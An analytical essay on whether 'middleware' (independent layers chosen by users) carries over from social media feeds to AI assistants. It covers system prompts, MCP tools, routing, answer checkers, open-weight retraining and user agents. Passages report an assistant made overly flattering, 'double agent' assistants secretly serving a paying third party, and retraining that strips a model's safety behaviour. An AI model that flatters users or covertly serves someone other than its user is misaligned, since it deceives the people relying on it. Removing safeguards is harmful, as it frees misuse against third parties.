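In *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control*, Fordham law professor Olivier Sylvain (2024) calls the campaign for middleware "laudable but mostly speculative and inapposite". In his view, it assumes that consumers can control what happens to them online, a theory experience has already disproved. Platforms know a great deal about their users, who know very little about the platforms, and more settings do not close that gap. Sylvain wants reformers to stop looking to users for the solution and seek enforceable limits on how companies design their services and on commercial surveillance. He thinks middleware distracts from those limits.

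Sylvain and Zuckerman debated middleware at the Knight First Amendment Institute, as Tyler (2026) reports in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*. Zuckerman conceded that middleware is "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution", but also called it "a way of showing that another world is possible". He cited smartphones' weekly screen-time reports as a sign that people might think harder about their media habits if given the chance. Sylvain replied that focusing on the user "doubles down on the problem we have now".

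The Bluesky figures give Sylvain some support. Most people seem to keep the default feed even where choosing another is free and easy. A change to the default also reaches people who would never open a settings menu. In October 2025 Bluesky began putting replies it judged toxic or spammy behind an extra click, unless they came from someone the reader follows. Bluesky (2026) says that daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. The figure is the company's own, and fewer reports don't necessarily mean less abuse, but no outside feed or labeler has shown a comparable drop.

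The evidence gives less support to the idea that outsiders know too little to compete. The For You feed recommends posts using only public likes, and it has become the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Piccardi's team did not need X's records of who clicked on what, because a language model could judge the posts from their text. For You might be hard to copy on other platforms, though, because they may not publish likes as Bluesky does.

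A user who picks an outside feed may also understand it no better than the one it replaces. Zhou and colleagues found that most feeds come with no information about how they choose posts beyond a description, and some lack even that. The user can still leave more easily than before, which has some value.

These studies leave Sylvain's complaint about surveillance largely unanswered. An extension that reorders the feed on X does not stop X from recording what people do there. Middleware's supporters could accept this and back privacy law as well, and Zuckerman and Brickman do present middleware as a complement to regulation. None of the data here show whether middleware draws reformers' political effort away from stricter rules.

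Zuckerman's more modest claim holds up better. The experiments showed that alternative rankings can work on the largest platforms, at least on desktop computers, without driving users away in large numbers. Nobody has yet shown that such a ranking led a platform to change its practices.

### Does choice make echo chambers worse?

Even Fukuyama expected some people to choose filters that confirmed their prejudices. The study by Piccardi and colleagues supports this worry. Its extension made people feel warmer towards the other party, but when the researchers reversed the setting, adding only about 11 hostile posts a day, people felt colder. A partisan group could offer such a feed on purpose.

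People may also dislike the feeds that would do them good. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the algorithm that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also lowered people's ratings of their experience the most. If users could choose, many would presumably stop using it. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation almost as much (0.042) without a significant drop in ratings. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, an experiment on Bluesky, found that an alternative ranking gave people a more accurate view of social norms without reducing their enjoyment.

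It is not clear that like-minded content does much harm by itself. In the Meta experiments, showing people less of it did not make them less polarised. Piccardi and colleagues note that experiments showing people more content from the other side have both reduced and increased polarisation. They suspect that the hostility of content matters more than whether people agree with it. If they are right, a conservative or progressive feed could be fairly harmless as long as it did not consist of attacks on the other side. However, the Meta experiments covered a limited period and removed only some like-minded posts, so they did not test what happens when people move into a feed that contains nothing else.

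The feeds that people run on Bluesky are mildly reassuring. Most of those in the interviews concerned hobbies, art, games, fandoms or science, and only a few dealt with news or politics. But the researchers picked a small sample, and a few popular partisan feeds could matter more than hundreds about hobbies. Sokoto and colleagues found that blocked accounts tend to be among the most politically engaged and the most toxic, so people who block them may see less disagreement, less abuse or both.

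None of these experiments let participants choose their own ranking. They measure how an assigned ranking affects users, but the fear about echo chambers is largely about which users would choose which ranking. To test that fear, researchers would have to offer some users a real menu of feeds, withhold it from others and compare the two groups some months later.

The group without the menu would not have a neutral feed either. Before Piccardi and colleagues changed the feeds, about one in ten posts their participants saw on X met the definition of hostile. The figure for X as a whole is probably lower, because the study selected people who saw at least some political content. But for users like these, a filter they chose could make things worse only if it showed them more hostility than X already did.

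## Where could an independent layer sit in an AI assistant?

A feed ranker, such as Facebook's or X's, orders posts that people have already written, so a middleware company can arrange the same posts differently. Fukuyama's early examples also relied on the items already existing. He told Stanford HAI that a provider might filter product searches for items that are eco-friendly or made in America, which works because the shop already has a list of items.

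An AI assistant writes its answer after the user asks, so there is usually no list for a third party to reorder. An assistant that searches the web first does have a list of pages, but the user mostly sees the answer the model writes from them. For this reason, Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that neutrality rules designed for search engines will weaken unless regulators add safeguards at "the answer layer".

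An outsider can still influence what goes into the model, which model answers, what happens to its output, or the model itself. The idea predates most of the products below. In notes for a talk, *Middleware Agents for Distributed Control of Internet Services*, Reisman (2024) suggested that once small models on people's phones started passing questions to large central ones, middleware could manage the connection and protect privacy.

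Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Economists disagree about how many jobs this would eliminate, and people who agree on that may still disagree about whether the gains are worth the losses. An independent layer could affect the answer in six places, whether or not that would be a good idea.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest method is to write instructions. A civic group could publish a paragraph telling the model to give the best case for and against any contested policy, say which claims economists dispute, and make no recommendation. The voter could paste this into the assistant's settings, or use an assistant whose developer has put it in the system prompt. A model that would otherwise have leaned towards a rise might then give both sides in its briefing.

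Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in 2025, work in a similar way. A skill is a folder containing written instructions, which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, loads when a task calls for them. Users can add skills written by others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models during use, lists skills among the tools for controlling what a model does.

The civic group would never see the voter's conversation. That is good for privacy, but the group could not tell whether the model had followed its instructions.

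Instructions that the voter pastes in also have limited authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The pasted text has no more authority than the voter, so it cannot override a root-level rule. It also cannot change what the model learned in training. If the model has a poor grasp of the research on wages, an instruction to be balanced will produce a summary that is balanced but still reflects that poor grasp.

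Users usually cannot read an assistant's system prompt. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this does not cover assistants that other companies build on its models. *AISPA* (2026) proposes a way to audit system prompts on behalf of users, which is another job an independent layer could do.

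### Sources and tools

A third party can also supply documents for the model to use. Developers often make a model answer from documents the system has just retrieved, a technique called grounding. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making AI applications accountable, describes grounding as the most widely adopted control at the application level.

Assistants increasingly reach outside sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic developed. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) compare it to a universal adapter. Without a standard, connecting 10 assistants to 100 services could take 1,000 pieces of software, one for each pair. With MCP, each assistant and each service needs to support the standard only once, which takes 110 pieces. The main software kits for building with MCP are now downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according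 to Model Context Protocol (2026). Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure is not a count of people.

Google's Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics, shows how the standard works. Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* launched a connection to it in September 2025. Users first had to run the software themselves, but Google now hosts it, as Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, explains. If the voter's assistant has this connection, a question about the minimum wage goes through these steps:

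1. The assistant's application, which MCP calls the host, creates a "client" for each outside service. Each client talks to exactly one service, called a server, and gets a list of the tools it offers.
2. The voter asks the question. The model reads it along with the descriptions of the tools and decides whether any of them would help.
3. If one would, the client sends the server a short request with the name of the tool and the terms to look up, such as household income by county.
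4. The server sends back the figures.
5. The host adds the figures to the text the model is working from, and the model writes its answer.

If the server needs more information from the user, such as which state to look at, it returns a request for it, and the client tries again with the answer attached.

The server learns very little about the voter. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. Data Commons would learn that somebody wanted county incomes, but not that the person was undecided about the minimum wage, unless the model mentioned it in the request.

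This is a sensible design for privacy, but it gives the outside source little influence. The Model Context Protocol's rules (2026) let the model decide when to call a tool, and recommend that a person always be able to refuse the call. A research institute could run a server of studies on the minimum wage, and the model might never consult it, or might quote only the one study that fit the answer it was already writing.

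The host also decides which servers it will connect to, and the service behind each server has to agree to take part. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. That audience is already much larger than the one for Bluesky's custom feeds, though most of these people are probably connecting their calendars and work files rather than looking for an independent view.

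Servers supply information to the model, and a feature called sampling has also given them one limited way to use it, by asking the host's model to write something for them. The July 2026 version of MCP discourages new use of sampling, but the feature will keep working for at least another twelve months.

An outside source can also bias an answer without appearing to. If a campaign for higher wages ran the server, the assistant would present the campaign's selection of studies to the voter as evidence, in its usual neutral tone. Citations help only if the voter checks who published the studies.

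### Routing the question to a different model

OpenRouter lets developers use models from many companies through one account and switch between them based on price or features. Some finished products offer a similar choice. Moure and colleagues describe how Perplexity, an AI search service, and Cursor, a code editor, built businesses on models from several providers.

A router could send the minimum-wage question to the model that did best on a test of even-handedness. It could also send the question to three models and show all the answers, which would again give an independent company a list of items to rank, much like a feed. But this would cost about three times as much, and many people use an assistant because they don't want to read three answers.

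A router receives the whole question, any earlier conversation the model needs, and usually the model's answer. It therefore receives far more information about the voter than an MCP server does. It needs an account with each model provider and cannot work inside ChatGPT or the Claude app, so the voter would have to use a different app.

A router cannot change how any of the models behaves, and a model reached through one may not behave as people expect from its name. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) could not reproduce chatbots' behaviour using the settings available through the API. Chatbots have "middle layers" between the model and the user, including the company's own routing, retrieval and personalisation, which outsiders cannot inspect or switch off one at a time. A voter who asked a router for the model behind ChatGPT might get a noticeably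 different answer from ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT's answers changed next month, an outsider could not tell whether a new model or new instructions had caused the change.

The voter also has to trust the router. A dishonest router could charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examines relays, which are services that pass requests on to a model. It covers the answers they return, the permissions they give to tools and the usage they bill for.

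### Checking or rewriting the answer

Reviewing an answer before the user relies on it is the closest equivalent to labeling a post. Software can do this in the user's browser or on a server between the model and the app.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes BITE, a Chrome extension that works on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. It detects when the user submits a question and when the answer appears, and copies the conversation text visible on the screen. BITE asks people to reflect on the answers and doesn't change them, but software that can read an answer on a web page can generally add a note to it too. Like the extensions that reorder feeds, such an extension needs no API, though a redesign of the page could break it.

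Outside software can also help people check an AI's work. *PageGuide* (2026) is a browser extension that answers questions about a web page and highlights the passages supporting each answer. In a user study, it raised the share of answers that people verified correctly from 65% to 77%, and cut the average time from 73 seconds to 67.

Highlighting would help the voter check a claim such as the number of workers who earn the minimum wage. It would not help much in deciding whether to raise the minimum wage, because no passage settles that question. A checking layer could instead add a note that the answer had ignored the effect on prices, or rewrite the answer to include it.

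A rewriting layer has its own language model, so it can supply a missing argument, which an extension that reorders a feed cannot do. The voter then depends on two models, and the second may have its own slant. Timing is another problem, because assistants usually display an answer as they write it. A checker has to either make the user wait or correct text the user has already started reading.

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, designed a layer that runs on the server. Tessa was a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, which suspended it in 2023 after it gave weight-loss advice to vulnerable people. The layer combines fixed rules about wording with a check by a language model, blocks any request that does not pass, and can escalate difficult cases. It stopped every unsafe prompt in their tests, but the prompts were synthetic and probably tidier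 than what distressed people type. The association would have had to install the layer, since Tessa's users could not.

A filter can check the question, the answer or both, and it can block a bad answer or rewrite it. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) treats these choices as trade-offs. Output filters are imperfect, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that one model built for the job often missed material that the written policy explicitly covered.

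A checker also has little access to how the model reached its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, but providers differ in how much of it they release. In documentation from May 2026, Ansari found that OpenAI gave developers only summaries. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary or neither. Google displayed the reasoning in its own console but sent developers only a coded signature. Even the full text may not reflect what the model did. A checker can therefore report that an answer left out job losses, but it usually can't tell whether the model considered them and decided they didn't matter.

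### Adapting an open-weight model

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

Running a model with published weights gives an outsider more control than any other method. Whoever runs the model can see every question, every answer and all of the written reasoning. Further training can change the model's tone, its opinions and what it refuses to discuss. The outsider needs a licence that allows the use, but no continuing permission from the developer. However, the original training data and whatever the developer did to the model before publishing it usually remain secret. This method cannot change ChatGPT or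 Claude, because their owners do not publish the weights.

Retraining can also remove a model's built-in safety behaviour. Ansari points out that filters and limits outside the model can survive retraining, but only if someone other than the user runs the platform. A model on a private laptop has no outside supervision. Critics of the big companies' refusals may see this as an advantage, but it also frees people with worse motives.

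A trade union and a small-business federation could each retrain the same model on their own research and publish the results. One version would recommend raising the minimum wage and the other would advise against it, both in the same confident tone. Either group could get a similar effect with a system prompt, but a slant in the weights is much harder to find than one in a prompt, which somebody could publish or leak.

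An adapted model fits the definition of middleware poorly because it replaces a dominant company's model instead of sitting between that model and the voter. It is still an independent service that the voter chooses, but it is closer to a rival social network than to a custom feed.

### An agent that acts for the user

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish platform agents, which belong to large companies and serve those companies' interests, from "agent advocates", which belong to their users and represent only them, as a lawyer represents a client. Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user can see what the advocates do and what data they collect.

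OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, has some of these features. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can work with models from several providers.

An agent could combine all the other methods. If a voter asked about the minimum wage, it could put the question to three models, collect official statistics, point out where the answers conflict and write a summary in the voter's preferred style. If the voter owned a café, it could open the café's accounts and estimate what a rise would cost. It could then draft and send a letter to the voter's representative.

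To do all this, the agent needs access to more of the voter's personal information than any other kind of layer does. Running the agent at home keeps the voter's files there, but anything it sends to an outside model still leaves the house.

The agent needs an account with each provider whose model it uses. On websites, it can work through an API with the owner's consent, or operate the page as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that closing an API stops only the agents that use it. They expect platforms to look for other ways to obstruct the rest.

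Most agents also rely on another developer's model for their judgement. An agent that runs on Claude may be independent of the shops and websites it visits, but Anthropic's training and rules still shape what it does. It can avoid them only by running on an open-weight model, and it then depends on whatever that model's developer built in.

### The six places compared

| Place | What the layer sees | What it can change | Whose permission it needs | What stays out of reach |
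|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, if it is only text | Tone, emphasis, structure, which sides the answer covers | The assistant's operator, who decides whether users can add instructions | Training, hidden reasoning, the provider's top-level rules |
| Sources and tools | The request sent to it, but not the whole conversation | The facts available to the model | The host, and the owner of the data | Whether the model consults the source, and how it uses it |
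| Routing | The whole question and usually the answer | Which model answers | Each model provider, through its API | The behaviour of every model on the list |
| Checking or rewriting | The finished answer, and usually the question | Anything in the text the user reads | None from the provider to read a page in the browser; the app's operator on a server | How the model reached its answer, and answers the provider has blocked |
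| Open-weight model | Everything | Almost everything, including refusals | The licence | The original training data, and models with unpublished weights |
| Agent | Whatever the user lets it open | Which models and sites it uses, what the user sees, what gets done | The user, the model provider and often the websites | The training and rules of the model it runs on |

### The layers that businesses already buy

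Companies already put layers like these between their staff and AI models, often using a gateway that all their AI traffic passes through. A gateway can record who asked what, limit spending, choose the model and apply filters. The design in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) removes personal information before a request reaches the model provider and sets hard limits on how many times the system may call a model or a tool. The July 2026 version of MCP makes gateways easier to run by putting the tool's name in the header of each request, so a gateway can approve or refuse the request without opening its contents.

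Filters are also sold commercially, often by the companies that sell the models. Ansari compares four suppliers. Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure. OpenAI offers a free checking service that developers can use before or after the model runs. Google lets developers choose among five levels of strictness for each of four kinds of harmful content, and adds some filters that they can't turn off. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers. A business that uses models from two of these companies has to manage two different systems, so an independent supplier could usefully sell it one set of rules that works the same way everywhere.

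This market shows that the technology works and that somebody will pay for it. But the buyer is the employer, so these products don't meet the requirement that users choose the service themselves. For example, Anthropic says its newer controls let an administrator approve a connection to an outside source once, after which staff have it the first time they log in. This is convenient, but it would also let a restaurant chain connect its staff assistant to a trade association's briefings. A waiter who asked about the minimum wage would then get an answer based on sources the employer had picked.

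Employers mostly want to prevent leaks, control costs and avoid legal trouble. Their spending is weak evidence of whether individuals would pay for a layer that served their own interests. Layers of that kind proved hard to fund on social media.

### Rules on top of rules

An independent layer may have to follow both a cloud company's rules and the model provider's, because many developers reach models through a cloud company. Ansari found that both sets of rules apply in that case. Google, for example, offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and checks images that customers send to those models for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters. It also logs questions and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy.

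Microsoft's cloud similarly filters questions sent to OpenAI's models. In the tests for *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), researchers asked o4-mini how to hunt down a person, and Microsoft's filter rejected the question before the model wrote anything. The researchers counted this as a refusal, although it came from the filter and not the model.

Few people would object to either check, but they mean that the same question to the same model can get different results depending on which company's servers handle it. Neither the user nor the middleware company can change the cloud company's rules or appeal them.

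A new layer can be stricter than the ones beneath it, but it can't restore an answer that one of them has blocked. A children's charity could therefore build a more cautious chatbot on top of almost any model. A group that thought existing assistants were too restrictive on politics would have to send its users to a different model or adapt an open one.

Privacy promises have the same limit. A middleware company might offer to delete every question as soon as it was answered, but if the company bought Claude Fable through Google's cloud, Google would still keep a copy for 60 days.

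## Does the argument for middleware carry over to AI assistants?

An independent layer for an AI assistant is technically possible, but people may not need one. Fukuyama's group based its case for social media middleware on four claims: a few companies decide what most people see, users can't realistically leave because their friends are on the platform, the state should not take over those decisions, and independent services that compete for users can. Assistants differ from feeds in ways that affect all four claims.

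### Do a few companies decide?

Assistant use is concentrated by any measure, though the degree varies with the measure. According to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users in June 2026, Google's Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million. Together they had about 84% of the market, and no other assistant reached 5%. ChatGPT's share was 46%, below half for the first time, as Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026).

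Usage looks more lopsided when measured by visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions in September 2026 above 81%, with no rival reaching 10%, though it covers only six chatbots and leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's. Presumably many people have Gemini on their phones but mostly open ChatGPT, so visits are probably the better guide to influence.

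So a few companies do decide, and how much this matters depends partly on whether their models give different answers. If the models all give much the same answer about the minimum wage, a voter who asks three assistants gets little more variety of opinion than a voter who asks one.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. One question is whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models, Chinese and Western, landed in a narrow band to the left of the parliament's centre. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another slightly more (92.3%) than politicians in the same party did (88.6%).

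Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, based on the official booklets that voters receive. The leftward lean disappeared, and most models agreed most often with centrist parties. Their votes also differed. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Gemini refused to vote 98% of the time in the main test. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 proposals, though it may have memorized some of the results, since the votes had already taken place.

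Barmettler required one-word answers, which people rarely ask of an assistant. Still, the two tests together suggest that models share a general outlook but differ on particular decisions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in foreign affairs. Every model it tested except DeepSeek's agreed that China does not respect minority rights. On the Kuril Islands, the models from DeepSeek and the French company Mistral backed Russia, while the rest backed Japan.

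Models may also share habits that a reader would not notice in a single answer. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 11 models, 14 political topics and 16 languages. In every language, the models on average hedged more when they argued against something than when they argued for it.

Some researchers have gone further and warned of an "Artificial Hivemind", in which language models all produce the same ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence weaker than it looked. The original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but answers to the same prompt would look more alike anyway. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they left open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt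 reliably made the answers more varied. That is encouraging for middleware, because adding instructions is the easiest thing an independent layer can do.

### Can users simply leave?

Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends there. The voter can paste the same question into Claude and have a second answer within a minute, and nobody else has to switch. Many people probably use several assistants already, since Sensor Tower's market shares imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, which must count many people more than once.

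Easy switching between AI assistants would seriously weaken the case for middleware. Competition may then restrain the companies without any new institution, and a voter who dislikes ChatGPT's politics can use a competitor instead of adding a layer on top of ChatGPT. The problem is less serious where the competitors share the same outlook, because a voter who switches still gets the same slant.

Assistants also become harder to leave the more people use them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent that has learned about someone over years will serve that person much better than a new one can. They think this will make a general-purpose agent harder to leave than a website, and note that ChatGPT can already refer to all of a user's past conversations. People who have connected an assistant to their email, calendar and work files must also set up those connections again when they switch.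 Rules on moving data between assistants might make switching easier.

The best evidence of how attached people become to AI assistants is the Keep4o movement. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and at the launch it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

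Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which 6,270 accounts had written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two. These were the most common:

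| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked, or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and the fairness of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |

Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Wu concludes that people were less concerned with how to move than with whether any replacement would be good enough. But people who had found a replacement they liked had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag, so the low figure may partly reflect who was still posting.

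The study cannot show how common this attachment is. Its 6,270 accounts averaged about ten posts each, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users. The sorting has also been only partly checked. So far, one person has reclassified the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and their agreement with the models was moderate for several categories. The study does show that people can feel unable to leave a service even when none of their friends use it.

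Middleware would have helped these users only a little. An independent service could have stored a user's history and preferred style and applied them to the next model, which might have satisfied people who mainly valued the shared working history. But it could not have kept GPT-4o running, because OpenAI had not published the weights. It also could not have stopped OpenAI from switching models during sensitive or emotional conversations regardless of which model the user had picked, a practice the company confirmed in September 2025. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to interventions like this.

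Leaving an assistant is therefore easier than leaving Facebook, but it gets harder the longer someone stays. Middleware for Facebook was a substitute for leaving, whereas the most useful layer for assistants may be one that holds the user's memory and settings so that leaving stays easy.

### What should users be able to choose?

Fukuyama's reasons for keeping the state away from political content apply to assistants with little change. A government that could tell ChatGPT how to discuss the minimum wage would have a strong incentive to misuse that power. U.S. courts might not allow such control anyway. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) reads the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) as a strong signal that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about moderation, but this does not mean that every answer from an assistant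 has the same protection.

But besides discussing politics, assistants write code, draft letters and give instructions, and some of this help can injure people who never chose the assistant or any layer on it. Just as Keller could not consent on her cousin's behalf to a company reading the cousin's posts, a man looking for a former partner who is hiding from him cannot consent on her behalf to a layer that helps him find her.

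Whether users should control a setting depends on who bears the consequences. They should be able to choose the tone, length, bluntness and political balance of answers, and the sources the assistant relies on. A voter who wants the strongest case for a higher minimum wage, or wants every answer to lead with the views of a church or a trade union, is the main person affected by that choice. Voters do affect other people when they vote, but we already let them choose their own newspapers.

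Letting users choose sources also has limits. A user can prefer one economist's estimate of job losses to another's, but an invented study is still fake whatever the user prefers.

Some harms fall on the user but are still hard to leave to the user's choice. A person with an eating disorder might choose the layer that gives the weight-loss advice for which the association suspended Tessa. But adults are free to make many dangerous choices, and a layer that refused to discuss diets would fail many healthy people. A sensible compromise, though it won't protect everyone, is to let adults deliberately loosen such protections, with a warning, and to keep them on for children.

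Rules against helping with weapons, fraud, stalking or child sexual abuse have to be set by the model provider or by law, so that users can't switch them off. The provider can stop a request before anyone is hurt, but its rules are private and usually offer no appeal, which was Keller's complaint about Facebook. The law can be debated in public, but it mostly applies after the harm is done. For a model with published weights, the law may be the only option.

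This division fits the technology fairly well, because a layer can't undo the provider's refusals. But providers also refuse things that should be up to users. Gemini, for example, declined to vote on almost all of the Swiss referendums. Its neutrality harmed nobody's rights, and many people will think it was right, but a user who wanted its opinion could not get one by adding a layer.

Some supporters of user-controlled agents would draw the line differently. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) discusses a Google DeepMind paper which argues that an assistant must balance the claims of its user, its developer, society and the assistant itself. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) doubt that a developer can strike this balance for everyone. They want the balance to come from negotiation among agents that each serve a different person or community.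 That could work between a buyer and a seller, who can each bring an agent. It would not help the woman in hiding, who isn't part of the negotiation and doesn't know it is happening.

### Agents that work only for their users

The strongest argument for carrying middleware over to AI concerns agents, because agents take actions as well as answer questions. Reisman and Whitt distinguish how capable an agent is from how faithfully it represents its user, a quality they call "agentiality". They think the industry has focused on capability. They describe social media middleware as an early kind of faithful agent that guards its user's attention, and they propose others to manage private data, negotiate prices and deal with government offices.

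Whitt borrows the term "double agent" from the security expert Bruce Schneier for an assistant that seems to work for its user but works for somebody else. In Schneier's example, a chatbot plans your holiday, and you can't tell whether it picked the hotel because the hotel suits you or because the hotel paid the chatbot's maker.

Kapoor and colleagues explain why this could be worse than anything on social media. A recommender system uses statistics about millions of users to predict what will influence people, and its effect on any one person is usually small. An agent might learn about as much about its user as a close friend knows. Social media users also still get their news from several places, whereas someone whose agent does all their browsing sees only what the agent brings back. As people hand over more of their shopping to agents, they will also check less for themselves.

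Their alternative, the agent advocate, has three requirements.

The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own. A small company could build an advocate on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but Kapoor and colleagues call this "too fragile a foundation" because the provider might change its strategy. Models with published weights are safer, though a licence may forbid uses that take revenue from the company that released them, and Chinese models must comply with their government's censorship rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to develop public AI alongside the models that private companies build.

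Kapoor and colleagues also want open standards for interoperability and safety. Advocates would need shared protocols to communicate, and credentials showing what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. Transactions would pass through clearinghouses, modelled on payment networks, that monitor for fraud, collusion and harm to outsiders. This is their main answer to the objection that agents serving only their users will harm everyone else. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do a single job. That seems optimistic, since payment networks also do a single job and a business they refuse to serve is in serious trouble.

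Finally, they want market regulation to stop platforms from shutting advocates out, for instance by forbidding them to block agents from using their websites.

All three requirements depend to some degree on government, which weakens the claim that middleware keeps the state out. A state that pays for a public model will have some influence over how the model discusses the state. Kapoor and colleagues want public AI to guard against political as well as corporate control, but they say little about how to protect it from the politicians who fund it.

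Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Hundreds of millions of people use the big companies' chatbots even though alternatives exist, and they may prefer the same companies' agents for the same reasons. A firm that builds advocates may later be tempted to turn them into platform agents. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have mostly disappointed. They reply that agents can work across platforms, for example by combining several social media feeds, and that a company can build one without waiting for everyone else to join.

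This reply has some force. On Bluesky, users have to find feeds and labelers one by one, and few people bother. An agent could find them for the user. But the result would then depend on choosing the right agent, which users are badly placed to do. Goodman points out that even a well-meaning provider may not fully control what its agent does, and that the agent often has to guess what its user wants. A wrong guess about which shoes you would like can look like a paid promotion.

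A legal duty of loyalty could help users who can't check for themselves. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes one for both the company that trains the model and the company that runs the agent. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* makes a similar recommendation for agents that do work that people used to do for clients. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) notes that commercial AI providers generally do not accept such duties in their consumer terms.

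The argument for middleware is stronger for AI agents than for social media feeds, because a disloyal agent can spend its user's money. The evidence that independent companies could supply loyal agents is much weaker.

### Answers that nobody else sees

Posts and likes on Bluesky are public, so feeds and labelers there can build on what other people have done. An assistant writes a new answer for each person in private, so an independent checker has no likes, labels or complaints from other people to draw on and must judge each answer on its own.

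Privacy also makes a slanted layer harder to catch. If a partisan feed buries news of a scandal, a journalist can subscribe and see what is missing. Journalists can ask an assistant test questions too, but its answers may depend on the user's history and the wording of the question. Barmettler found that they can also depend on the language. Asked about the same referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so half the time. A journalist who found no slant in one language would therefore know little about the answers other users were getting.

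Supporters of middleware can reply, in part, that private answers can't go viral. An assistant mostly responds to people who have asked, so a layer that told its subscribers what they wanted to hear would not automatically reach anyone else. But a company that tilted a billion private conversations slightly in one direction would have the power that worried Fukuyama, and fewer people would see it happen.

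The lack of a shared feed therefore makes an independent check more desirable but also harder to do. Volunteers could donate their conversations to researchers, and auditors could send large batches of test questions to each layer. Both would cost more than watching a public feed.

### A layer that flatters

People may choose middleware that agrees with them. Some already seem to like assistants that their makers consider too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become overly flattering, and when it released GPT-5, it said it had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Thousands of people then campaigned to get GPT-4o back. An independent company that depends on subscriptions would have a reason to sell them something similar.

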